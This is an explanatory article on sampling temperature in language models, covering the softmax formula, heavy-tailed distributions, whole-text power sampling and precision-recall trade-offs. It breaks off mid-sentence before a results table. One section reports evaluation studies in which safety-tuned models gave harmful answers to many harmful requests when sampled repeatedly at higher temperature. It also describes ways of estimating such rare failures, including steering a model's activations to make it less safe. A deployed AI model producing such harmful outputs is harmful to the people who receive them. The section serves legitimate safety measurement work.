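# Sampling temperature and the balance between common and rare events in a trained model's outputs

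## What is sampling temperature?

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. The model generates text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for each candidate piece before choosing one. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely candidates, and a temperature above 1 shifts it towards the less likely ones.

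Practitioners mostly set the temperature by rule of thumb. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for turning a model's probabilities into text, lists temperature sampling among the most common methods and describes the search for a good value as ad-hoc experimentation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical settings of 0 for code and mathematics, 0.7 for factual tasks, and 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing. These settings are conventions, and only the value 1 and the limit at 0 have a special mathematical meaning.

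### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes generation step by step as a loop. The model takes in the text so far (the context) and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities and appends it to the context, and the process repeats.

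The draw works as if the line from 0 to 1 were cut into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. A random number generator picks a point on the line, and the token whose segment contains that point comes next. This step is the only deliberate source of randomness. Under fixed computing conditions, the same context always produces the same logits, and with the same random numbers, it also produces the same text.

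A single draw can greatly affect the rest of the output, because the sampled token becomes part of the context for every later token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token continuations.

### The formula

Temperature enters between the logits and the softmax. Write zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, which is a positive number. The probability of drawing token i is then

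qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

or softmax(z/T) for short. There is an equivalent form that uses only the model's ordinary probabilities pᵢ, the ones at T = 1. Two lines connect them, with Z standing for the sum of all the exp(zⱼ):

Since pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Z, it follows that exp(zᵢ/T) = (Z·pᵢ)^(1/T) = Z^(1/T) · pᵢ^(1/T).

The factor Z^(1/T) is the same for every token, so it cancels, leaving qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

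Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the tempered distribution. Before rescaling, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at any temperature.

Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has just three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "piano", with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the ordinary probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the logits double and the exponentials become 36, 9 and 1. At T = 2 the logits halve and the exponentials become 2.45, 1.73 and 1. Dividing by the sums gives:

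| Temperature | mat | sofa | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

The cat lands on the piano in about one in 46 sentences at the low temperature and nearly one in five at the high one. The frequency of outputs much rarer than one in ten changes by a much larger factor.

As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. At T = 0.1, "mat" already has probability 0.999. As T grows without bound, the distribution approaches uniform, which with a real vocabulary means gibberish. At T = 10, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. T = 0 would require division by zero. Hydari and Iqbal point out that software usually treats 0 as a special case and picks the most likely token, a procedure known as greedy decoding.

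Between those limits, every token keeps some probability because an exponential is never zero. Temperature alone can therefore make a token very unlikely but cannot exclude it. Excluding a token requires truncation, which sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero before the draw.

The temperature formula works on individual tokens, whatever they mean, so a lower temperature favours the answer that can be put in the fewest ways. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016), an essay written when recurrent neural networks were the usual language models, gives the example of someone who is asked for the day of the week. They say "I don't know" 30% of the time and name each of the seven days 10% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly names a day 70% of the time at T = 1 but only 43.75% of the time at T = 0.5, because "I don't know" is the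 most likely single answer and squaring the probabilities favours it. If the training data had recorded every named day as "I do know", the model would give that answer 84.5% of the time at T = 0.5.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening each token in turn is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of complete texts. Suppose "The" begins six possible sentences with probability 0.1 each, while "A" begins a single sentence with probability 0.4. Ordinary sampling at T = 0.5 squares and rescales the first token's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, which raises "The" to 0.69. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the seven full sentences would instead cut "The" to 0.27. The power form therefore holds exactly for each next token but only approximately for a paragraph. Applying it exactly to whole texts would require a sum over every possible output, which is infeasible for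 any realistic length.

### Entropy, the tail and two kinds of rarity

The standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, entropy, is the average of minus the log probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Lowering the temperature sharpens a distribution and reduces its entropy, and raising it does the reverse. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In the cat example, it is 0.86 bits at T = 0.5, 1.30 at T = 1 and 1.50 at T = 2. The maximum for three tokens is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely.

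The few likely outputs of a distribution make up its head and the many unlikely ones its tail. Language has a heavy tail, meaning that a small number of words account for much of any text and an enormous number of others seldom appear. More training data reduces the influence of this tail only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) analyses a simplified model that memorises word counts and samples from them, and calculates how often it would emit a token that occurred exactly once in its training data. This chance depends on how fast word frequencies fall with rank. At the rate measured in a collection of short stories, a thousand times more data only about halves the chance. At the steeper rate measured in computer code, the same increase cuts it to a tenth.

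An event can be rare in the real data, like the name of an obscure village, or rare under the model, meaning that the model gives it a low probability in the context at hand. The village's name is rare in the data as a whole, but a good model makes it likely in a sentence about the village church. The correct answer to a hard question may have a probability of only one in a thousand under the model, with many wrong answers about as likely. Temperature acts only on rarity under the model, because the formula adjusts the model's own probabilities and uses no other input from the data. Even at T = 1, the tail of the model's distribution contains many bad tokens. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes an "unreliable tail" of very unlikely tokens that are still drawn occasionally and lead to degenerate text.

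### Why a temperature of 1 is special

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model has to predict each token of a vast body of text from the tokens before it. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss: minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the data. This loss has two parts, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*:

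loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

The first part is a property of the text, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If "mat" follows a certain context 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6. Training by cross-entropy thus aims to match the frequencies in the data, and sampling at T = 1 aims to reproduce them, while choosing any other temperature deliberately changes them.

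Real models come close to this aim, at least one token at a time. They tend to be calibrated, meaning that among the cases where a model gives a token a 70% probability, that token comes next in about 70% of them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should produce calibration almost automatically. A model that was consistently too confident could lower its loss with a simple adjustment, and training should already have made adjustments that easy. A wrong overall temperature would be about the easiest error to fix, because temperature is a single number.

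Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested for that error in 45 public base models (models with pre-training only), ranging from 7 million to 73 billion parameters. For each model, they found the temperature at which it best predicted part of a sample of recent web text, then tested that temperature on the rest. The largest gain was 0.4 thousandths of a bit per byte, for a model whose total loss is close to one bit per byte. For several models, the refitted temperature did slightly worse than a temperature of 1. More flexible corrections, which could treat likely and unlikely tokens differently, gained up to 3.6 thousandths of a bit per byte. The probabilities are therefore imperfect, but a single temperature cannot correct most of the error.

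One reason to move away from a temperature of 1 is that matching the data token by token does not guarantee good long texts. The context is always human writing during training, but in use it fills up with the model's own output, including any unlikely tokens it has sampled, and the errors compound. Cao and colleagues let base models of up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs at T = 1. The entropy per token rose as the texts grew longer, whereas the models' loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. On Wikipedia and the stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered the entropy but raised the loss on human text, because the sharpened model covered less of what people write.

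Raising the temperature makes the drift worse because it flattens the distribution from which each token is drawn and also changes the contexts in which later tokens are drawn. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) measured the entropy of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on competition mathematics. The entropy rose with the sampling temperature even though they computed it from the model's probabilities before temperature was applied. Unlikely tokens had led the model into text where it was less certain what came next.

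T = 1 also becomes less special after pre-training. Most models that people talk to have had further training that rewards preferred answers rather than matching frequencies. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) show in *Know When You're Wrong* that this training sharpens the distribution because an answer with even a slightly higher reward gains probability with each update until it approaches certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning on instructions broke the calibration they saw in base models. Sampling such a model at T = 1 still uses the model's own probabilities, but these no longer estimate how often anything occurs in human text.

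### Where the name comes from

Under the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. At low temperatures the system is almost always in its lowest-energy states, and as the temperature rises it spends more time in higher-energy ones. Replacing −E with the logit z and dropping k gives exp(z/T), the numerator of softmax(z/T).

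Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) brought the term "temperature" into neural networks in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*. A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that are each on or off, and each pattern of units has an energy. A unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is how much lower the network's energy is with the unit on, and T is "a parameter that acts like temperature". This is the softmax for two options. The randomness is there because a network that only ever moves to lower energy gets stuck in the first local minimum it reaches. Ackley and colleagues took the random rule from a 1953 method for simulating physical systems by Metropolis and colleagues. They took the idea of annealing, which means starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly, from Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983). In one of the Boltzmann machine experiments,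 the temperature was lowered from 20 to 15, then 12, then 10.

Ackley and colleagues trained the network in that paper to generate patterns with the same frequencies as its training examples. They measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the loss of a language model. At any temperature above 0, the network could give a pattern zero probability only with infinitely large connection weights, so they added a little noise to the training examples to give every pattern some chance of occurring.

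### Temperature in use and temperature in training

When temperature is applied only at the time of use, the model's weights are the same at 0.5 as at 2, so a user who dislikes the result can change the setting for the next request.

This is no longer so when tempered outputs become training material, which can happen in several ways. A small model can learn to imitate a larger one's probabilities after temperature has softened them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the training procedure scores them and adjusts the weights accordingly. A model can also train on text that it sampled itself, which is already common practice. Xie and colleagues, for instance, had Qwen3-4B write its own solutions to school mathematics problems, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them. Its accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training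 on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%.

When a developer trains a new model on another model's samples, the sampling temperature determines which frequencies the new model learns to match. In the cat example, if the developer samples at T = 0.5, "piano" makes up about 2% of the new data, and cross-entropy training will push the new model towards 2%. Setting the new model's temperature to 1 then reproduces the 2%, because the original 10% is no longer in the data.

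## How much more or less likely do rare outputs become?

The rarer an output is under the model, the more changing the temperature alters its frequency. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 can turn a one-in-a-thousand output into roughly a one-in-a-million output, and raising it to 2 can make that output appear about once in 40 draws.

### The ratio law

The tempered probabilities of two tokens i and j have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves

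qᵢ/qⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two outputs to the power 1/T, whatever else is in the vocabulary. At T = 0.5, odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1, and odds of 1,000 to 1 become a million to 1. Even a temperature close to 1 has a large effect on very rare outputs. At T = 0.9, odds of 10 to 1 become only about 13 to 1, but odds of a billion to 1 become ten billion to 1.

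Suppose a model continues "For breakfast she had" with "toast", "porridge", "curry" or "gravel", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001.

| Temperature | toast | porridge | curry | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.0099% | 1 in 818,000 |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 21.8% | 6.9% | 1 in 43 |

Toast is 900 times as likely as gravel at T = 1, 810,000 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 30 times as likely at T = 2. The chance of never seeing gravel in 1,000 continuations is 37% at T = 1 (0.999^1000), 99.9% at T = 0.5 and about one in 13 billion at T = 2.

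### Which outputs gain as the temperature rises

The ratio law compares outputs with each other. To find out whether a particular output becomes more common, take the logarithm of its tempered probability:

log qᵢ = (1/T) log pᵢ − log Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The derivative of this with respect to 1/T is

log pᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ

The sum is the average log probability, with each output weighted by its tempered probability. Raising T lowers 1/T, so an output becomes more likely if its own log probability is below that average and less likely if it is above.

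In the breakfast example at T = 1, the average corresponds to a threshold probability of 0.70, so raising the temperature slightly makes toast less likely and everything else more likely. The threshold falls to 0.34 at T = 2 because unlikely outputs carry more weight in the average as the temperature rises. Near T = 5.5 it reaches 0.09, the original probability of porridge. Porridge peaks there at 27.6% and then declines towards 25%, an equal share among the four outputs. Curry and gravel keep becoming more likely as the temperature rises, regardless of whether they are good outputs.

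### When a long tail outweighs the head

With four outputs, the combined probability of the unlikely ones stays small unless the temperature is very high. In a real vocabulary, this depends as much on the number of unlikely tokens as on their individual probabilities.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the word at rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^s, with s close to 1 in human languages. *Mirostat* (2020), a paper on controlling the randomness of generated text, works out what temperature does to such a distribution. Raising 1/r^s to the power 1/T gives 1/r^(s/T), which is another Zipf distribution with exponent s/T. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and s = 1, the shares are:

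| Temperature | Exponent | Ten likeliest tokens | All tokens beyond rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 94.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 1 | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 86.1% |

At T = 2, the most likely token is still 224 times as likely as the least likely one, but the 49,000 tokens beyond rank 1,000 together account for most of the draws. When T is below s, the exponent exceeds 1 and the total weight of the tail stays bounded however large the vocabulary is. When T is at or above s, the total grows without limit as the vocabulary grows, so a long enough tail outweighs any fixed number of top-ranked tokens.

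Zipf's law describes whole collections of text, whereas temperature acts on the probabilities in a single context. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single contexts. Among the top-ranked tokens, logits fall roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of rank, so the probabilities are approximately Zipfian, with an exponent that varies by context. Sampling at temperature T divides that exponent by T. Because the pattern holds only for the top-ranked tokens, the table's figures for the far tail are illustrative and shouldn't be read as predictions for any real model.

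Generated text shows the same tendency. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) measured word frequencies in the output of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The exponent fell as the temperature rose, and at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9 it matched the exponent of a Dickens corpus.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole texts

The ratio law does not hold for whole texts under ordinary sampling, because the program rescales the probabilities at every step. In the earlier example of six sentences beginning with "The" and one beginning with "A", tempering each token at T = 0.5 gives the "A" sentence a probability of 31%, while tempering whole sentences at the same temperature gives it 73%.

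The gap arises because the two methods treat the tokens after the first one differently. Squaring takes "The" from 0.6 to 0.36 and "A" from 0.4 to 0.16 under both methods. The six continuations of "The" each have a probability of 1/6, so their squares add up to 1/6. Token-level sampling rescales that sum to 1, but sequence-level tempering leaves it at 1/6, which gives "The" a weight of 0.36 × 1/6 = 0.06, against 0.16 for "A". The methods also have opposite effects at T = 2, where token-level tempering raises the probability of the "A" sentence from 40% to 45% and sequence-level tempering lowers it to 25%.

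This discrepancy is the normal case. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the rescaling factors along a text multiply to the same number for every possible text. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give an exact expression for the difference. Under sequence-level tempering, the next token's probability is proportional to

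p^(1/T) × ζ

where ζ is the sum, over every possible continuation, of that continuation's probability raised to the power 1/T. In the example, ζ is 1/6 after "The" and 1 after "A". At temperatures below 1, ζ is large when a few continuations dominate and small when the probability is spread over many.

The total probability of a text therefore does not determine how ordinary temperature changes its frequency. A text that results from 100 choices between two equally likely tokens has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31 at every temperature. Another text might have one token of probability 0.001, with a single alternative of probability 0.999, and every other token certain. Its probability falls from one in a thousand at T = 1 to about one in a million at T = 0.5. Temperature has its largest effect on rare texts that depend on a few unlikely choices.

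### Attempts to temper whole texts

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call ordinary temperature "myopic". In their example, a model choosing an action gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature to suppress the irrelevant answers also suppresses "close door", because the other two actions share a first word.

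One remedy is to train the model further on weighted texts. For a target temperature T, each text x is weighted in proportion to p(x)^((1−T)/T), so likelier texts count for more when T is below 1. Sampling from the resulting model takes no more computation than usual. But the weights vary so much over long texts that the GPT-2 experiments used a horizon of only eight tokens and a mild T of 0.95.

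The gains were small and inconsistent. On analogy questions where three of the answer choices began with the same word, GPT-2 large improved from 29.0% to 31.7% under greedy decoding, but GPT-2 small fell from 27.5% to 23.0%. The method also lowered GPT-2 large's score on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, from 0.76 without tempering to 0.41 with a whole-text temperature of 0.9. An ordinary temperature of 0.8 gave a score of 0.57.

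*Reasoning with Sampling* leaves the model's weights unchanged and tries to sample from the distribution proportional to p(x)^4, known as a power distribution, which corresponds to a whole-text temperature of 0.25. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything after it. It then computes the ratio of the new version's probability to the old one's under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the sampler is to propose each version. If the ratio is at least 1, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise, the new version replaces it with a probability equal to the ratio. After ten such attempts, the program adds the next block. With unlimited attempts, this procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), would sample exactly from the power distribution. With ten, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as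 ordinary sampling on competition mathematics.

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. At each step their program takes the eight likeliest candidates, generates eight trial continuations from each and weights the candidates accordingly. In the setting where MCMC was slowest, this cut the time per prompt from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Their results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), were:

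| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary sampling, T = 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power distribution, MCMC | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Power distribution, trial continuations | 70.8% | 75.6% | 34.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, most of the gain over T = 1 comes from ordinary low temperature, and whole-text methods add about eight points. Other work has reduced the computation further. *Power-SMC* (2026) keeps a population of partial texts and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than MCMC and matches or beats it on 13 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, find that the power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few clustered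 points where the next token is uncertain, so their sampler concentrates its computation there.

It is doubtful, though, that these samplers reach the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tracked 64 candidate texts through a Power-SMC run and found that by the end they shared only six distinct beginnings. A cruder method kept the four most likely of 16 partial texts every 64 tokens and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

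Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with ordinary sampling at T = 0.25, and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 35.1%. Phi-3.5-mini gained only two points on MATH500 and still scored below Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1, so short texts tend to be more likely, and sharpening the distribution over whole texts favours them.

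Results on harder problems also call for caution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the MCMC sampler to 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2022 to 2024. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of them with the sampler, the same share as with ordinary sampling at T = 0.6. Across all the AIME problems tested, including 30 more from 2025, the sampler raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Much of the benefit on easier benchmarks therefore seems to come from selecting likely texts, and exact whole-text tempering has not yet been shown to be a better target.

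### Rare failures in testing and deployment

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 requests, but it will occur about ten times in a million requests after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own failure probability pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is then

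1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can approach 1 even when every pᵢ is tiny.

Each probability pᵢ applies at only one temperature. If "gravel" is a failure, a million samples contain about one failure at T = 0.5, 1,000 at T = 1 and 23,000 at T = 2. A developer who tests at 0.5 and deploys at 1 would underestimate the failure rate about 800-fold, and testing with more samples would not correct the error.

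Greedy decoding with one answer per query is a common extreme case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested safety-tuned models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at T = 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

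These comparisons change the temperature and the number of answers together, so they do not isolate the effect of either. They also rely on an automated judge, and one false alarm per 10,000 answers would be enough to flag about 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms would explain the Llama figure only if they were much more common on Llama's answers.

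*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports on prompts that models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At T = 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the sampled answers were harmful, depending on the model. The paper describes this risk as low, but at a rate of 1%, a million such requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

#### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of a large deployment from the worst queries in a small test. They measure the failure probability p of each test query and take the ten highest values. They then fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

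In one set of tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, a forecasting method used 900 queries to predict the highest failure probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases.

The forecasts assume that deployment brings the same kinds of queries as the test, and the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test. Changing the temperature would also invalidate the forecasts, because it multiplies different queries' failure probabilities by different factors. The developer would have to measure those probabilities again at the new temperature.

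#### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare event by sampling from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then multiplying each occurrence by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. Raising the temperature can produce such a distribution. In the breakfast example, 1,000 draws at T = 2 contain gravel about 23 times, give or take five. Each occurrence counts for 0.001/0.023, or about 0.043, so the estimate is close to the true rate of one in 1,000. The same number of draws at T = 1 would contain gravel once on average and often not at all.

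This works less well for long texts because the ratios multiply from token to token and a few samples can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, and mix the altered model with the original to keep the two close. Their estimates match those from direct sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The altered model must still produce the failures the original would produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if it seldom does, the correction factors become very large and the estimate can collapse.

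#### Rare failures at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from sampling, but a model can still fail on rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study this in transformers of one, two and four layers. They define a distribution of random inputs and ask how often a particular token has the highest logit. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates, which range from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Their estimation methods were limited to 65,536 model runs, and direct sampling with that many runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

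The most accurate methods used importance sampling over inputs, searching for ones that raise the target token's logit. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail was less accurate, but it can produce an estimate even when no search finds a failing input.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the single rare event with a chain of less rare ones. Their method moves a population of activations towards the failure one threshold at a time and multiplies the fractions that pass each threshold. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. With a much larger penalty for underestimates, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Both studies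 cover only single-token outputs from very small models, which is far from estimating how often a deployed model will write a harmful paragraph.

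## Does a higher temperature bring out rare correct outputs or mostly errors?

A higher temperature brings out both rare correct outputs and errors, because a model's low-probability outputs include both. As the temperature rises, correct outputs that the model rarely produced become more common at first, but errors increase faster and eventually displace them. Some small open models already produce mostly gibberish on longer answers at a temperature of 1.3.

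### Why the tail contains both

At most points in a text, only a small fraction of the vocabulary fits the grammar and meaning. The softmax still gives every token some probability, so a little always goes to tens of thousands of tokens that don't fit.

Training also penalises a model for making that remainder too small. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the loss on a token grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero. Unless a model can identify the impossible tokens exactly, it gets a lower loss by giving every token a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

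model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × nearly uniform noise

where λ is close to 1. This is an idealisation, but it shows why rare events are hard to tell from errors. If λ is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the noise adds about 2 in 10 million to every token's probability. A valid token with a true probability of 1 in 10 million then ends up only one and a half times as likely as nonsense.

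*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) analyses another source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A model computes the logits for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently from one context to the next. As a result, some tokens get probabilities that are too high or too low as a side effect of fitting others.

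### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, and recall is the share of valid outputs that the model covers. The simplest definition of recall counts an output as covered if its probability is above zero. This definition isn't useful for studying temperature, because a softmax gives every text some probability, so recall is always 100%.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, use a version that compares amounts of probability instead. With P(x) for the true probability of a text and Q(x) for its probability under the model, the definitions are

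precision: α_λ = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x))

recall: β_λ = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

where the sums run over all possible texts. This λ is a setting of the measure and has nothing to do with the λ in the mixture above. Precision uses a large λ, so that almost all the probability the model places on valid texts counts. Recall uses a small one. At λ = 0.1, a text counts as fully covered if the model produces it at least a tenth as often as it really occurs.

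### Why recall rises and then falls

Verine and colleagues prove a limit on precision at any temperature T:

α_λ ≤ (N / V^L) × e^(ZL/T)

Here N is the number of valid texts of L tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and Z is the largest gap between any two logits. The limit on recall is the same expression divided by λ.

The bound follows from the softmax. No token can have a probability above e^(Z/T)/V, so no text of L tokens can have a probability above (e^(Z/T)/V)^L. Summing this limit over the N valid texts gives the bound on precision. As T grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the bound approaches N/V^L, the fraction of all possible token strings that are valid. Verine and colleagues call this fraction the sparsity of the language, and for real text it is tiny.

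The bound is of little use at ordinary temperatures. For example, if the logits span 30 units and 1% of tokens are valid at each position, it stays above 100% until T reaches about 6.5. To see what happens at lower temperatures, Verine and colleagues analyse an artificial model that is perfect except at two positions. At one, it favours some valid tokens over others that should be equally likely, and at the other, it gives a little probability to invalid tokens.

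Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, of which ten are valid at each position. At the uneven position, five valid tokens share 90% of the probability and the five neglected ones share 10%. At the noisy position, the ten valid tokens share 99% and the 990 invalid ones share 1%. Multiplying the tempered probabilities gives:

| Temperature | Valid texts with a neglected token | Invalid texts |
|---|---|---|
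| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 82.2% |

Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the valid tokens at the uneven position, which helps recall. At the noisy position, it moves probability to the invalid tokens, which outnumber the valid ones 99 to 1. Valid texts with a neglected token become more common up to a temperature of about 1.5 and then decline. In a longer text, the decline would start at a lower temperature. With twenty noisy positions, 82% of texts would be valid at T = 1 and only 2% at T = 1.5.

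Verine and colleagues show that, in the general case, recall must eventually fall as temperature rises if the valid tokens are few compared with the vocabulary, or if the model was already a good approximation of the target distribution.

### Measurements on real tasks

Verine and colleagues estimated how few tokens are valid in practice, using a Llama 3 model as a stand-in for the true distribution. At each position, they counted how many of the most likely tokens were needed to cover 90% of the probability. They kept the highest count in each text and took the geometric mean across texts. The result was 0.03% of the vocabulary for CodeContests, a set of programming problems, and 3.86% for WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts.

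These numbers depend heavily on the cut-off. Covering 99% of the probability takes 8.08% of the vocabulary for code and 24.9% for stories, and some of those extra tokens are presumably the reference model's own errors. But even by the highest estimate, three quarters of the vocabulary is invalid.

In the clearest test of the theory, Verine and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to write two-digit multiplications with the answer modulo 97, and made some leading digits artificially scarce in the training data. Because every valid output is known, they could measure precision and recall directly. As temperature increased, recall rose to a peak and then fell to zero.

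The gains were smaller on two realistic tasks, writing stories and writing programs. For stories, Verine and colleagues judged coverage by whether human and generated texts lay close together in GPT-2 Large's internal representation. For programs, they measured precision as the share of single attempts that were correct (pass@1), and recall as the increase in the chance of success when the model made 100 attempts instead of one (pass@100 minus pass@1). On both tasks, recall improved little or not at all as the temperature rose, and then fell. Lowering the temperature usually improved precision but reduced recall.

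The recall measure for programs subtracts pass@1, so it can rise simply because the model fails more often on the first attempt.

### Training for recall instead

If temperature can't recover the neglected outputs, a developer can try to train the model to cover them. Verine and colleagues do this by changing how much each training token counts. One of their losses, c-Div, multiplies the usual loss on a token by q^(1−α), where q is the probability the model currently gives the token. With α = 1.4, a token with probability 0.001 is weighted about six times as heavily as one with probability 0.1. Another loss, λ-PR, ignores tokens whose probability is already above a threshold.

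c-Div turns out to be closely related to temperature. For a single context, its average update is zero when the model's probabilities are proportional to the true ones raised to the power 1/α. A model with enough capacity would therefore learn the true distribution tempered at T = α. Flattening the true distribution leaves impossible tokens at zero, whereas flattening the model's approximation at the time of use amplifies its errors.

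At T = 1, the results for stories and for MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming tasks, included:

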